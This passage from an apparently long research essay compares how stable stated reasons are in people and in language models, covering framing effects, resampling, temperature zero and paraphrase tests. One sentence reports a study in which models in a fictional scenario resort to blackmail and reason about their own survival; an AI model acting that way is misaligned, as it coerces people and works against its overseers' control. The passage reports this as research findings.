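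The changes in goals had less effect on the overall result. For 37 of the patients, the researchers could score how much the stay had helped with the patient's goals, once using the goals from the first interview and once using those from the second. The intraclass correlation between the two scores was 0.77. An overall score can therefore be fairly stable even though the items behind it change, and a choice may likewise be fairly stable even though the reasons given for it change.

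### Reasons that come to mind

The political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed in 1992 that most people hold a mixture of considerations on each issue, some of which conflict, rather than a ready-made opinion. When an interviewer asks a question, people base their answer on the few considerations that come to mind at that moment, which depend on recent events, the conversation so far and the question itself.

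Suppose, for example, that a voter has six considerations about a new tram line, four in favor and two against. Each time someone asks her opinion, she recalls three of the six at random and sides with the majority of those three. She will support the tram line 80% of the time, and she will take the same side in two separate interviews 68% of the time. Now suppose she also gives a reason, picked at random from the recalled considerations that support her answer. If she supports the line in both interviews, she will give the same reason only 25% of the time. Her views have not changed between the interviews, and each reason did contribute to the answer it came with.

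The example assumes that all considerations are equally easy to recall, but some come to mind much more readily than others, so people will repeat themselves more than this voter does. Still, a person whose considerations mostly favor one side will give a stable answer, though her reasons for it may vary if she has many of them. A person with evenly balanced considerations will often change her answer as well.

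When people retake questionnaires that ask them to pick a few items from a wide range, their choices change, as this account predicts. Van der Kluit and colleagues cite research on a tool that has patients choose up to five areas of life to assess. When patients repeated it, they changed 1.7 areas on average, and 21% chose three to five new ones. In studies of a similar tool, between 35% and 81% of participants chose new areas.

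The account could also explain part of the dilemma results. A participant who thinks first of the five workers may want the visitor to push the switch, but a week later may think first of the one who would die. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest related causes that they did not test, including passing emotions, tiredness and the influence of other people. They also say that some of the changes may be measurement error, for instance because participants did not take the stories seriously enough to form a judgment.

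Later events can also change the reason a person gives. Someone who resigned after an argument with her boss, and then found a job with much better pay, may come to believe that she left for the money, reconstructing her reason from how things turned out. This is a problem for any follow-up that treats the later answer as the true one, including the telephone calls after 18 months. A researcher could check for it by comparing leavers whose new jobs paid more with leavers whose new jobs did not. If only the first group had become more likely to cite money since their exit interviews, reconstruction would be a likely cause.

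The direction of the changes helps somewhat to distinguish the causes. If different considerations come to mind by chance, changes should run about equally in both directions, and old reasons should reappear. The hospital patients' changes were roughly balanced: they selected 100 goals only in the first interview and 128 only in the second. When people are hiding something from one audience, the changes should mostly go one way, as with complaints about supervision at Campion's university. A real change of mind should last. The third wave of the dilemma study was useful because two interviews can't distinguish a lasting change from a temporary one.

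Knouse describes a proposal by Giacalone and Knouse (1989) for collecting better evidence. Several months after the exit interview, the employer would pay former employees for a second interview and ask whether any of their answers had changed and, if so, why. A third interview would show whether the new reasons lasted. However, asking people to analyze their reasons can affect what they later think and do, so such a study would also need a group that gave no reasons in between.

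### Remembering the first answer

Like the hiring panel member, people in all of these studies may have repeated answers they remembered. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite research in which people judged leaders who abandoned a moral position to be hypocritical and ineffective, so people have a good motive to stick to an earlier answer. The problem may be worse for reasons than for ratings, since "I left for better pay" is probably easier to remember than a number on a seven-point scale.

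Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names between the first two waves to make the stories harder to recognize. This probably did not hide the repetition from many people, because 46.5% later reported having thought about the stories or discussed them outside the study. Between the second and third waves, the average correlation rose to 0.74 and reversals fell to 12%. Participants may have remembered more of their answers by then, and their opinions may also have settled with practice. The 47 people who dropped out or failed the last attention check may also have been less consistent than those who remained.

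A longer delay gives people more time to both forget their answers and change their minds. The hospital patients, interviewed a day apart, could easily have remembered some of their answers, and their health could still have changed between interviews. After 18 months, former employees would have forgotten much of what they said in the exit interview, but a lot had happened to them since. Researchers can help separate these effects by randomly assigning people to different delays. If agreement falls quickly over the first few days and then levels off, memory probably explains much of the early agreement, at least for opinions that rarely change within a week.

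Filler questions are questions that a researcher puts between the first asking and the second. They keep the respondent from holding the first answer in mind, so a researcher can repeat a question within one session, when the respondent's circumstances have hardly changed. They don't erase the memory of that answer, though, and they can raise new considerations. Fillers about crime, for example, could affect the second answer to a question about police funding. Placing the question in a long list of similar ones works in much the same way, because 21 answers are harder to remember than one.

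Neither delay nor fillers remove the wish to look consistent. It helps if people don't expect the repetition, and van der Kluit and colleagues did not tell the hospital patients that they would ask again. For a later round of telephone interviews, they asked permission to call back with some questions but did not say which. Campion told leavers not to feel constrained by what they had told their supervisor or co-workers. A researcher can also send a different interviewer, who did not hear the first answer. But this changes the audience, and Knouse notes that departing employees give managers different information than they give outsiders.

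## Sampling the same model again

Sampling a language model again in a fresh conversation avoids most of these problems. If two replies to the same prompt differ, the cause is the random draw of tokens or small numerical differences in the computation.

Suppose a prompt asks a model to compare two job candidates, Tim and Arya, give its main reason and then choose one. In two runs, the reply begins "The deciding factor is". The next token is "experience" with probability 0.6 and "education" with probability 0.4. The model samples "experience" in the first run, so it writes about years in similar roles and chooses Tim. In the second run, it samples "education", compares degrees and chooses Arya.

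Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, call a token like this a forking token. They had GPT-3.5 answer a question, went back to each token of the reply, swapped in the likely alternatives, and let the model finish the text 30 times from each one. One question required the model to identify an American actress from her date of birth. Before the model wrote a name, the most common final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. Once it had written "Mia", the final answer switched to Mia Sara, which was wrong. Some forks were much less obvious. In one math problem, the answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis.

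The researchers found at least one of these abrupt changes in 63% of replies to a puzzle about the last letters of names, and in none of the replies about coin flips. They tracked only final answers, so the study shows directly that one token can change a conclusion, but not how often a token changes the stated reason but leaves the conclusion the same. They also suggest, without testing it, that a person who says "hole" instead of "hotel" by mistake while telling a story will probably not change the story to fit, but that a model might.

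Differences can also build up slowly. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a DeepSeek model 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint that favored a wrong answer. For each question, they took reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted more and more of it into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 completions at each point. The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, with no jump at any one sentence.

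### Answer first or reason first

If a model names a candidate before explaining why, its explanations may vary from run to run without affecting the choice. If it gives the reason first, a different reason can change the choice. Suppose the model chooses Tim 90% of the time after writing about experience, but only 30% of the time after writing about education. If it writes about experience in 60% of runs and education in the other 40%, it will choose Tim in 66% of runs overall.

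Comparing explanations only across runs that made the same choice makes this model's reasons look more stable than they are overall. The model cites experience in 60% of all runs but in 82% of the runs where it chooses Tim, because it usually chooses Arya when it cites education. Reason agreement is therefore higher among the runs that choose Tim (0.70) than over all runs (0.52).

A reason stated before an answer may still have little influence on it. Macar and colleagues studied a fictional scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail and write about their own survival in their reasoning. When the researchers resampled the reasoning until such sentences no longer appeared, the models' decisions hardly changed. Sentences had more effect in a hiring task. The researchers picked eight prompts on which a small model, Qwen3-8B, often changed its decision about interviewing a candidate,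 and measured how that decision shifted after each kind of sentence. Remarks that a previous job was "more senior" shifted it strongly toward rejection.

Many current models write a long stretch of reasoning, then an answer, then a short explanation for the user, so they give reasons both before and after the answer.

Asking a model to explain before giving its verdict can also change the verdict. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models judge posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When the models had to explain first, 22.8% of their verdicts differed from those they gave when the verdict came first. Across three runs of the same prompt, the verdicts did not match in 8.3% of cases.

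The gap between these figures probably overstates the effect of order. The researchers tested order on 100 posts with equal numbers of four kinds of verdict. They did the repeated runs on the full collection of 2,939 posts, where more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, the most stable kind of verdict.

### Temperature zero

At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score. In the hiring example, it would choose "experience" every time, and ten runs should give ten identical explanations. They would also be identical if "experience" had a probability of 0.99, so their consistency doesn't show how likely the alternative was. At temperature 1, the model in the example would still write "education" in about four runs out of ten.

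Even at temperature zero, the replies may differ. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Rounding alone doesn't explain the differences, because the same additions in the same order give the same result each time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process requests from many users in batches, and that the size of a batch can change how the server adds up the numbers. The same prompt can get slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is. Willison (2025) quotes a post by the company Thinking Machines Lab that calls this the primary reason replies vary on nearly all such services.

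The differences are tiny, but they can reverse the order of two tokens whose scores are almost equal, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes. The rest of the text then follows from the new token, as it does after a random draw. At temperatures above zero, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical noise had a significant effect on tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and a negligible one on tokens that were almost certain or almost impossible. Operators can prevent this variation by making the computation independent of the batch, but LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%.

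Some services do not offer temperature zero. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) tested commercial models on 70 prompts about blood glucose meters, sending each one five times on each of two days. Eight of the services rejected a temperature of zero, and four from Google accepted the setting but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature zero, but some of its assessments still changed.

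One item in that study concerned whether a test had included enough meters and measurements. In two runs of the same prompt, the model cited the same document but relied on different studies within it and reached opposite conclusions. In three other runs, it answered that it could not determine whether there were enough.

### Same answer, different reason

Two runs can give the same answer for the same reason, the same answer for different reasons, or different answers. In the hiring example with the reason first, these outcomes have probabilities of about 39%, 16% and 45%. A researcher who compares only the answers will see about 55% agreement and won't know that the reasons differed in almost a third of the pairs with matching answers.

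Most studies of repeated runs measure only whether the answers agree. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that GPT-4.1 gave the same moral verdict all three times on 96.1% of posts, compared with 86.6% for DeepSeek V3. They also analyzed how confident or tentative the explanations sounded, but not whether they gave the same reason. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) repeated moral questions after days or weeks and found that answers agreed 97.5% of the time for Claude Haiku, 98.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 85.6% for a model called Luna.

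Studies of grading have the same limitation. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model graded 435 exams four times. It gave 49.0% of students the same total every time, and 94.7% the same pass or fail result. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) had models grade the programming homework of 23 students five times. GPT-4.1 repeated its score exactly for 65.2% of students, and GPT-5 for only 13.0%. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), which used temperature zero, structured questions got the same mark in all five runs about 90% of the time, but only about 10% of essay marks were identical. An identical total may also hide a change of reasons, because a lost mark on one question can cancel a gained mark on another.

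The term "reasoning consistency" can be misleading. *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) defines it as the share of solutions that reach the most common final answer, so a model could score perfectly while giving a different argument each time.

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 measure whether the reason changes while the answer stays the same. Shergadwala's audit of personnel documents comes close, because its verdicts hardly ever changed. The model judges ran at temperature zero and wrote each justification before the verdict, so different justifications still led to the same verdict. When the judges checked whether a career statement felt action-oriented, they might cite "transform" in one run and "lead" in another. Their justifications were most stable, at 99%, when they checked for a specific phrase about an employee's area for growth, because the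 document then gave them only one thing to cite.

The most direct evidence from medicine comes from *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026). The study tested six models on 150 multiple-choice questions of the kind used in US medical licensing exams, and asked each model every question ten times at temperature 0.7. Each reply had to contain step-by-step reasoning, three to five key clinical factors, and an answer. The table shows how often each model gave its most common answer, the average cosine similarity of its reasoning texts, and the average proportional overlap between its lists of factors.

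| Model | Most common answer | Similarity of reasoning text | Overlap of key factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| OpenBioLLM | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.03 |

Two lists of five factors that share one factor have an overlap of 0.11, so even the highest figure in the last column means roughly one factor in common. The researchers compared all pairs of runs, including pairs with different answers. Different answers can't explain MedGemma's low overlap, because at least 92% of its pairs must have had the same answer. Even if the other pairs shared no factors, the overlap for pairs with the same answer would be only about 0.08.

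Differences in wording are a more serious problem. Bolla and colleagues do not explain how they decided that two factors matched. If they counted "cardiac anomalies" and "congenital heart defect" as different factors, much of the change would be in wording only. Using a fixed list of factors removed most of the apparent change in Pawar and colleagues' experiment, and could do the same here. The study is good evidence that models with stable answers state their reasons differently from run to run, but weaker evidence that the reasons themselves change so much.

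A cleaner study would keep only pairs of replies with the same answer and have human coders sort the reasons. *Seeing Sarcasm Through Different Eyes* (2025) discarded pairs of explanations with different labels, but it compared replies to different versions of a prompt instead of repeated runs of one prompt. It also measured the similarity of the texts instead of having human coders sort the reasons.

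### Why open-ended replies can be so alike

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that questions with many acceptable answers often don't produce the most varied replies. The researchers collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to GPT-4, such as for a joke, a slogan or a short essay, and selected 100 for the experiment. They tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered each request 50 times.

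The researchers sampled at a temperature of 1.0, drawing only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. They turned every reply into an embedding and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of replies to the same request. For the 25 main models, this average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. For the full set of models, which included many smaller ones, the share was about 70%. Under a setting meant to increase variety, with a temperature of 2.0, 61.2% still exceeded 0.8.

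Replies from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the 1,250 replies formed two main groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page. For each request, the 50 most similar replies came from an average of about eight of the 25 models. Still, a model's replies were usually more similar to each other than to other models' replies. GPT-4o's replies had an average similarity of 0.88 to each other and 0.81 to DeepSeek-V3's.

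The researchers also tested whether rewording the requests would make the replies more varied. They took 30 of the requests, had GPT-4.1 write four paraphrases of each, and collected 20 replies to every version from 42 models. The average similarity was 0.821 between replies to the same wording and 0.781 between replies to the original and replies to a paraphrase. Rewording therefore made little difference to the overall content and style of the replies.

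Random pairs of replies from the whole experiment had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs were replies to different requests. Two slogans for the same phone case will be fairly similar even if the ideas behind them differ. The study also measured the similarity of the replies themselves, not of reasons for a choice.

A model can give very similar replies to an open-ended prompt and still give unstable reasons for a close decision. How much its answers vary depends on how it spreads probability across them, not on how many would be acceptable. Thousands of metaphors for time would do, but if the model gives "river" most of the probability, most runs will use it. A choice between Tim and Arya has only two possible answers, but the model will often change its answer if each has about half the probability. Reasons can vary in the same way, so a model may always choose Tim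 but cite his experience in about half the runs and his education in the rest.

Similarity scores can also miss a change of reason, as with the sentences about the cheapest and the lightest laptop. In the medical study, MiniMax-M2.5's reasoning texts had an average similarity of 0.88, but its lists of key factors had an overlap of only 0.06. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that models' style was similarly uniform across different moral dilemmas. Their average scores on a scale of stages of moral reasoning ranged only from 5.28 for a dilemma about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem, although the facts of the two cases have little in common.

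### Majority votes and lists of answers

Researchers made practical use of variation between samples before they studied it as a property of reasons. In self-consistency decoding, which Wang and colleagues introduced in the early 2020s, a model works through the same problem several times, and the most common answer is used. With five independent runs on a yes-or-no question, the majority will be right 84% of the time if each run has a 70% chance of being right. If that chance is only 40%, the majority will be right 32% of the time, so voting lowers the accuracy of a model that is usually wrong.

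The vote counts only the answers, not the reasons given for them. *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (2025) used the method to classify people's speech. A model produced five pairs of a rationale and a label, and only the labels were counted, so five matching labels would count the same even if their rationales contradicted each other. A later variant, in *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025), restarts the model from several points within one piece of reasoning and takes the most common answer, so its vote also leaves out the reasons. It raised accuracy by up to 13% on a set of competition math problems.

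Bolla and colleagues warn against treating agreement as a sign of good reasons. They removed from the question each factor a model had cited and checked whether the answer changed. The more consistent a model's answers to a question were, the less often removing a factor changed them (correlation −0.47). But easy questions alone could produce this pattern. If a case contains several clues to the same diagnosis, a model can use all of them, give the same answer every time and still get it right when one is missing.

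A user can ask a model for several answers in one reply instead of sampling it many times. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, 2025) compared these two approaches and a third on school math problems, using five Qwen3 models. In parallel sampling, each solution came from a separate run. In enumeration, the model listed different solutions in a single reply. In iteration, the researchers asked for one solution at a time and showed the model its earlier ones.

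They measured variety as the share of arithmetic steps in a set of solutions that were unique. With parallel sampling, this was between 31% and 48%. Five identical solutions would normally score 20%, so the models sometimes took different routes, even though each set contained at most 1.24 different final answers on average. Enumeration scored between 56% and 65%, but it produced fewer solutions, which raises the score. Even two identical solutions would normally score 50%. Iteration is a fairer comparison because it usually produced almost as many solutions as parallel sampling, or more, and it scored between 56% and 80%. The extra variety sometimes came with more errors. For one model, average accuracy fell from 94% with parallel sampling to 73% with iteration.

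Asking a model for several reasons in one reply shows which reasons it can produce, but not how often it would give each one unprompted. If a user asks for five reasons to choose Tim, the model will probably name five different ones, because its earlier reasons are in its context and it has been instructed not to repeat them. Measuring frequency requires separate runs, which might show that experience comes up in eight replies out of ten and education in two. This is true whether the spread is more like one person's changing answers or the answers of many people.

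Separate runs can still miss rare reasons. If a model gives a certain reason in 10% of runs, ten runs will miss it 35% of the time, and twenty runs will miss it 12% of the time. A researcher can use a list to find candidate reasons for a codebook, then count them in fresh conversations.

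## Rewording the question

In a paraphrase test, the new wording must not change any consideration that bears on the choice. "Which candidate would you hire?" and "Which of these two people would you give the job to?" meet this condition, because everything that counts for or against Tim or Arya is the same in both. Classic decision theory similarly requires that two descriptions of the same options lead a rational person to the same choice, as Kühberger explains in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (2023).

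It can be hard to tell whether a wording meets this standard. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first program would save 200 people and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group read about the same programs in terms of deaths, so the description of the certain program was "400 people will die". McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, report that 72% chose the certain program when they read about lives saved, but only 22% when they read about deaths.

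If exactly 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, and the two descriptions are equivalent. But the psychologist David Mandel proposed that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". The certain program would then save at least 200 people under the first wording and at most 200 under the second, which is a good reason to prefer it only under the first. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman discuss this explanation in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, but doubt that it accounts for their own results. If it did, a wording should have the same effect every time, but its effect was weaker on participants who had just answered a similar problem in the opposite wording.

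Smaller changes can also add content. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to imagine a creature living on another planet, and one of its five rewordings said that the creature had "evolved" there. A model that then described the creature's ancestors would be responding to new information. In research on moral judgment, some studies ask whether an act is "right" and others whether it is "permissible" or "appropriate". *It's not right but it's permitted* notes that researchers treat these words as synonyms, although evidence is mixed on whether participants do.

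### Giving people both versions

McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments on moral judgments, with 49,564 participants, that described outcomes positively in one version and negatively in the other. When different people read each version, their ratings differed by an average of 0.50 standard deviations. At that size, a random person from the group with the higher average would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if wording had no effect. Small studies with weak results seem to have gone unpublished, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.22 standard deviations, which reduces the 64% to about 56%.

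Comparing two groups gives only a range for how many people a wording affects. In the disease experiment, the gap between 72% and 22% means that at least 50% of people would have chosen differently under the other description. The share could be as high as 94% if everyone who took the certain program in the version about deaths would have gambled in the version about lives saved.

To find out, researchers have to give the same people both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing effect and concluded that their results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. They describe all earlier research on moral framing as comparing different groups, but McDonald and colleagues found 19 articles that had tested the same people twice. The average effect in those articles was 0.67. This cannot be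 compared with 0.50 because it is the average change divided by how much the changes vary, rather than by how much people's ratings vary.

People who see both versions of a question may notice the connection and make their answers match. Aczel, Szollosi and Bago (2018) explain in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs* that researchers therefore put filler questions or a delay between the two. All of these studies concern judgments, so they don't show whether people's reasons change with the wording.

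### Philosophers and the order of cases

One response to this research is that trained philosophers would do better. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this the expertise defense. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested it by changing the order in which philosophers and other people read pairs of moral cases.

In one pair of scenarios, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, you can stop it by pushing a heavy man into its path. People who read Push first tended to condemn pushing the man and then to rate flipping the switch as about equally bad. People who read Switch first were more willing to accept flipping the switch, but they still condemned pushing the man. The order affected philosophers' answers about as much as other people's.

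The researchers then asked about a general principle, the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good outcome is worse than harming them as a side effect of bringing it about. The doctrine would justify treating Push as worse than Switch. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed it if they had read Switch first, but only 46% if they had read Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases worked in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among those with a philosophy PhD and a background in ethics, they were 62% and 29%. All of the philosophers had read every case before they answered, so they had the same information.

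This is the closest the human evidence on wording and order comes to stated reasons. Schwitzgebel interprets this to mean that the order influenced some philosophers' judgments, and that they then chose a principle to justify those judgments. But nobody asked the philosophers why they had judged the cases as they did, only whether harming someone as a means was better, worse or the same.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also did not find the effect on principles in their larger 2015 study, where they discuss Mandel's explanation. The study included 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. The order of the cases again changed their judgments. Across both groups, 24% rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, and 45% did when Push came first. But 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when Switch came first and 62% when Switch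 came second, a difference that could easily be chance.

In the later study, unlike in the earlier one, participants answered disease-type problems before the question about the doctrine, and half were told to reflect. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original ones, too few to settle the matter. There is therefore strong evidence that order affects philosophers' judgments of cases, but only weak evidence that it affects the principles they endorse.

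Another result suggests that people's principles can follow their reactions to a case. Instead of Push, some participants read Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. The doctrine treats the two cases alike because both use a death as a means, but 60% of non-philosophers endorsed it after reading Push and 50% after reading Drop. Philosophers showed a smaller difference in the same direction, 63% against 57%, which may be due to chance.

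Wording affected philosophers' answers despite their expertise, even when they were told to reflect. In problems like Tversky and Kahneman's, 79% of them took the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, and 32% when they were described as lives saved. Participants in the reflection group had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider other ways of describing the case. They took roughly twice as long as the others, but the effects were no smaller.

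### Rating, choosing and matching

The way a researcher asks for a judgment can also reverse it. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) compared killing one person directly to save many others with killing one person indirectly to save a few. In six studies with 719 participants in total, people rated the direct killing as worse when they judged each act separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they judged the acts side by side. The reversal occurred whether different groups or the same people did the two tasks.

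The researchers found further reversals with a matching task, in which people typically fill in a number that would make two options equally good. People's answers favored direct killing to save many people more often in matching than when they chose between the acts or rated them. Those who said they trusted their intuitions more were more susceptible to these reversals.

Landy and colleagues treat the tasks as equivalent and conclude that people construct at least some moral judgments in the moment. That fits the account that people answer from the considerations that come to mind when they are asked. But judging two acts together makes it much easier to see that one saves many more lives. A person could reasonably give that as the reason for the new judgment, so some reversals may not be errors.

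### Paraphrased questions for models

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested whether rewording a question changes a model's answer. They took about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six standard tests, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each, and gave all six versions to 34 models. On average, a model's answer varied across the versions for 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the test. The researchers always took the model's most probable answer, so random sampling did not cause these differences.

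This figure depends on the number of wordings. If a model gave a stray answer to 5% of wordings, independently of each other, it would give more than one answer to about 26% of questions asked in six wordings. The researchers found that disagreement rose with each paraphrase they added. The average also includes some very weak models. Among larger models, the more accurate ones were also more consistent (correlation 0.79), while among smaller models, the more accurate ones were less consistent. A model can be perfectly consistent by always picking the same option, regardless of the question.

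Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, checked their paraphrases more strictly. They discarded any that shared too many words with the original, then had one model judge whether each paraphrase asked for exactly the same information and another test whether the two versions entailed each other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and mostly agreed that the versions were equivalent, with agreement between 92% and 98% depending on the question set.

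They also found instability that average scores hide. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of a set of difficult factual questions correctly in the original wording and averaged 37.4% across all wordings. But on 29.7% of the questions, its result changed between correct, incorrect and not attempted depending on the wording. The average barely moved because gains on some questions canceled losses on others. For math problems, the share with changed results was 15.1% on one test and 7.7% on a harder one. Across the 13 models, the highest share on any test was about 47%.

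Larger models in the Qwen 3 family were more stable than smaller ones. Long reasoning before the answer also helped but didn't remove the problem. The newest models in the study, GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, date from 2025, so current models may be more stable.

These figures do not show whether people or models are more sensitive to wording, because Tversky and Kahneman's descriptions lead people toward different options, while the paraphrases for models were meant to be neutral. A fair comparison would use the same wordings for both.

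Both studies of models also scored only answers. Lunardi and colleagues told the models to reply with just a number, so there were no explanations to compare. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) did examine reasons. Models explained why a text was or wasn't toxic, then answered further prompts about their reasons, such as whether one reason alone was enough to make the text toxic. All but the largest model, Llama-70B, failed to uphold the reasons they had given. But the follow-up prompts were new questions instead of rewordings of the original, so the study did not test the effect of paraphrasing.

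### Telling wording from chance

A model may give a different reason after a rewording only because its replies vary from run to run. To test whether the rewording itself had an effect, a researcher can draw several replies to each wording and compare how much the reasons vary between wordings with how much they vary within one.

Suppose a researcher asks a model "Which candidate would you hire, and why?" in ten new conversations and "Who should get the job, and why?" in ten more. The model chooses Tim every time.

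| Wording | Cites experience | Cites education | Reason agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which candidate would you hire?" | 8 | 2 | 0.64 |
| "Who should get the job?" | 4 | 6 | 0.47 |
| One reply from each | | | 0.44 |

Two replies to the same wording of a question give the same reason 56% of the time on average, compared with 44% for replies to different wordings. Rewording the question therefore lowers agreement by only about 12 percentage points, and most of the disagreement would occur even if the wording stayed the same.

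Even this difference might be due to chance. If the researcher split the twenty replies at random into two groups of ten, the groups would differ by at least four mentions of experience about 17% of the time. With forty replies to each wording and the same proportions, the difference would be sixteen mentions, and a random split would produce a difference at least that large less than once in a thousand times.

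With one reply per wording, the researcher could not make this comparison. The two reasons would differ 56% of the time, and the researcher could easily attribute every difference to the wording. But if wording had no effect and the model cited experience in 60% of runs under every wording, single replies to two wordings would still differ 48% of the time. With six wordings, the replies would include more than one reason about 95% of the time.

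The same problem affects numerical scores. If each wording gets $n$ replies and the researcher averages them, the expected variance between those averages is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{wording}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{sampling}}}{n}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}$ is the variance that wording causes, and $\sigma^2_{\text{sampling}}$ is the variance between replies to the same wording. If these are 1 and 4, a test with one reply per wording will show a variance of 5 on average, five times the true effect. With ten replies per wording, the average falls to 1.4, and the researcher can estimate the excess 0.4 from the variation among replies to the same wording and subtract it.

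In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) collected enough replies to separate the effect of prompts from variation between runs. They gave 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten prompts asking for uses for a plastic bottle, and ran each prompt 100 times. Differences between prompts explained 4% of the variance in the number of ideas, and differences in how prompts affected each model explained another 11%. Repeated runs of the same model on the same prompt accounted for 34%. A researcher who tested one model with a single reply per prompt could not separate these three sources, and would overestimate the variance due to prompts about threefold.

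The overestimate would be only about a fifth for the originality of the ideas, because prompts mattered much more and repeated runs varied less. But several of the prompts added advice, an example or a creative persona, so the large effect on originality isn't evidence that paraphrasing alone changes it.

Running the model at temperature zero removes most of the sampling noise. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) did this with 30 versions of each prompt, and measured the noise separately with ten runs of one version. However, at temperature zero a tiny shift in probability can reverse the answer, while a much larger one can leave it unchanged. If the probability that the model chooses Tim falls from 0.51 to 0.49 when the question is reworded, its answer will switch, but it won't if the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55. The same problem affects the studies by Lunardi,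 Faghih and their colleagues.

Collecting more replies doesn't make up for testing too few wordings. A thousand replies to each of two wordings would show precisely how those two differ, but very little about other ways of asking. There may also be no single wording that researchers can rely on. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 50 prompts for models that score texts and found no feature of the wording that consistently raised agreement between models.

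Tests of explanations probably need more replies per question than tests of answers. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered 44 identically worded questions about a research paper eight times. The average cosine similarity between replies was 0.92 for factual questions but 0.55 for questions that required a justification. Those justifications were about the paper, not the model's own choices, and some of the difference is probably phrasing. Still, a researcher who reworded such a question once and got a rather different explanation would learn little about the effect of the rewording. The comparison of paraphrases in *Artificial Hivemind* was more informative because it included the similarity of replies to the same wording.

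Studies of people also need a baseline in which the same question is repeated unchanged. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong repeated their dilemmas this way, 14% of judgments crossed the midpoint. If 25% crossed it in a similar study that reworded the question, wording might explain fewer than half of the reversals. Researchers can check this by randomly assigning some participants to see the same wording twice. This gives the average effect for the group, but it can't show which individuals changed their answers because of the wording. That would require asking each person many times, but people remember their earlier answers.

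## What happens when the speaker is shown a false record of its choice

A researcher can show people a false record of their choice, in which another option has replaced the one they picked, and ask them to explain it. People who accept the swapped option as their own show choice blindness, and many of them give reasons for choosing it. Those reasons can't describe what led them to choose the option, because they never chose it.

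### The face experiment

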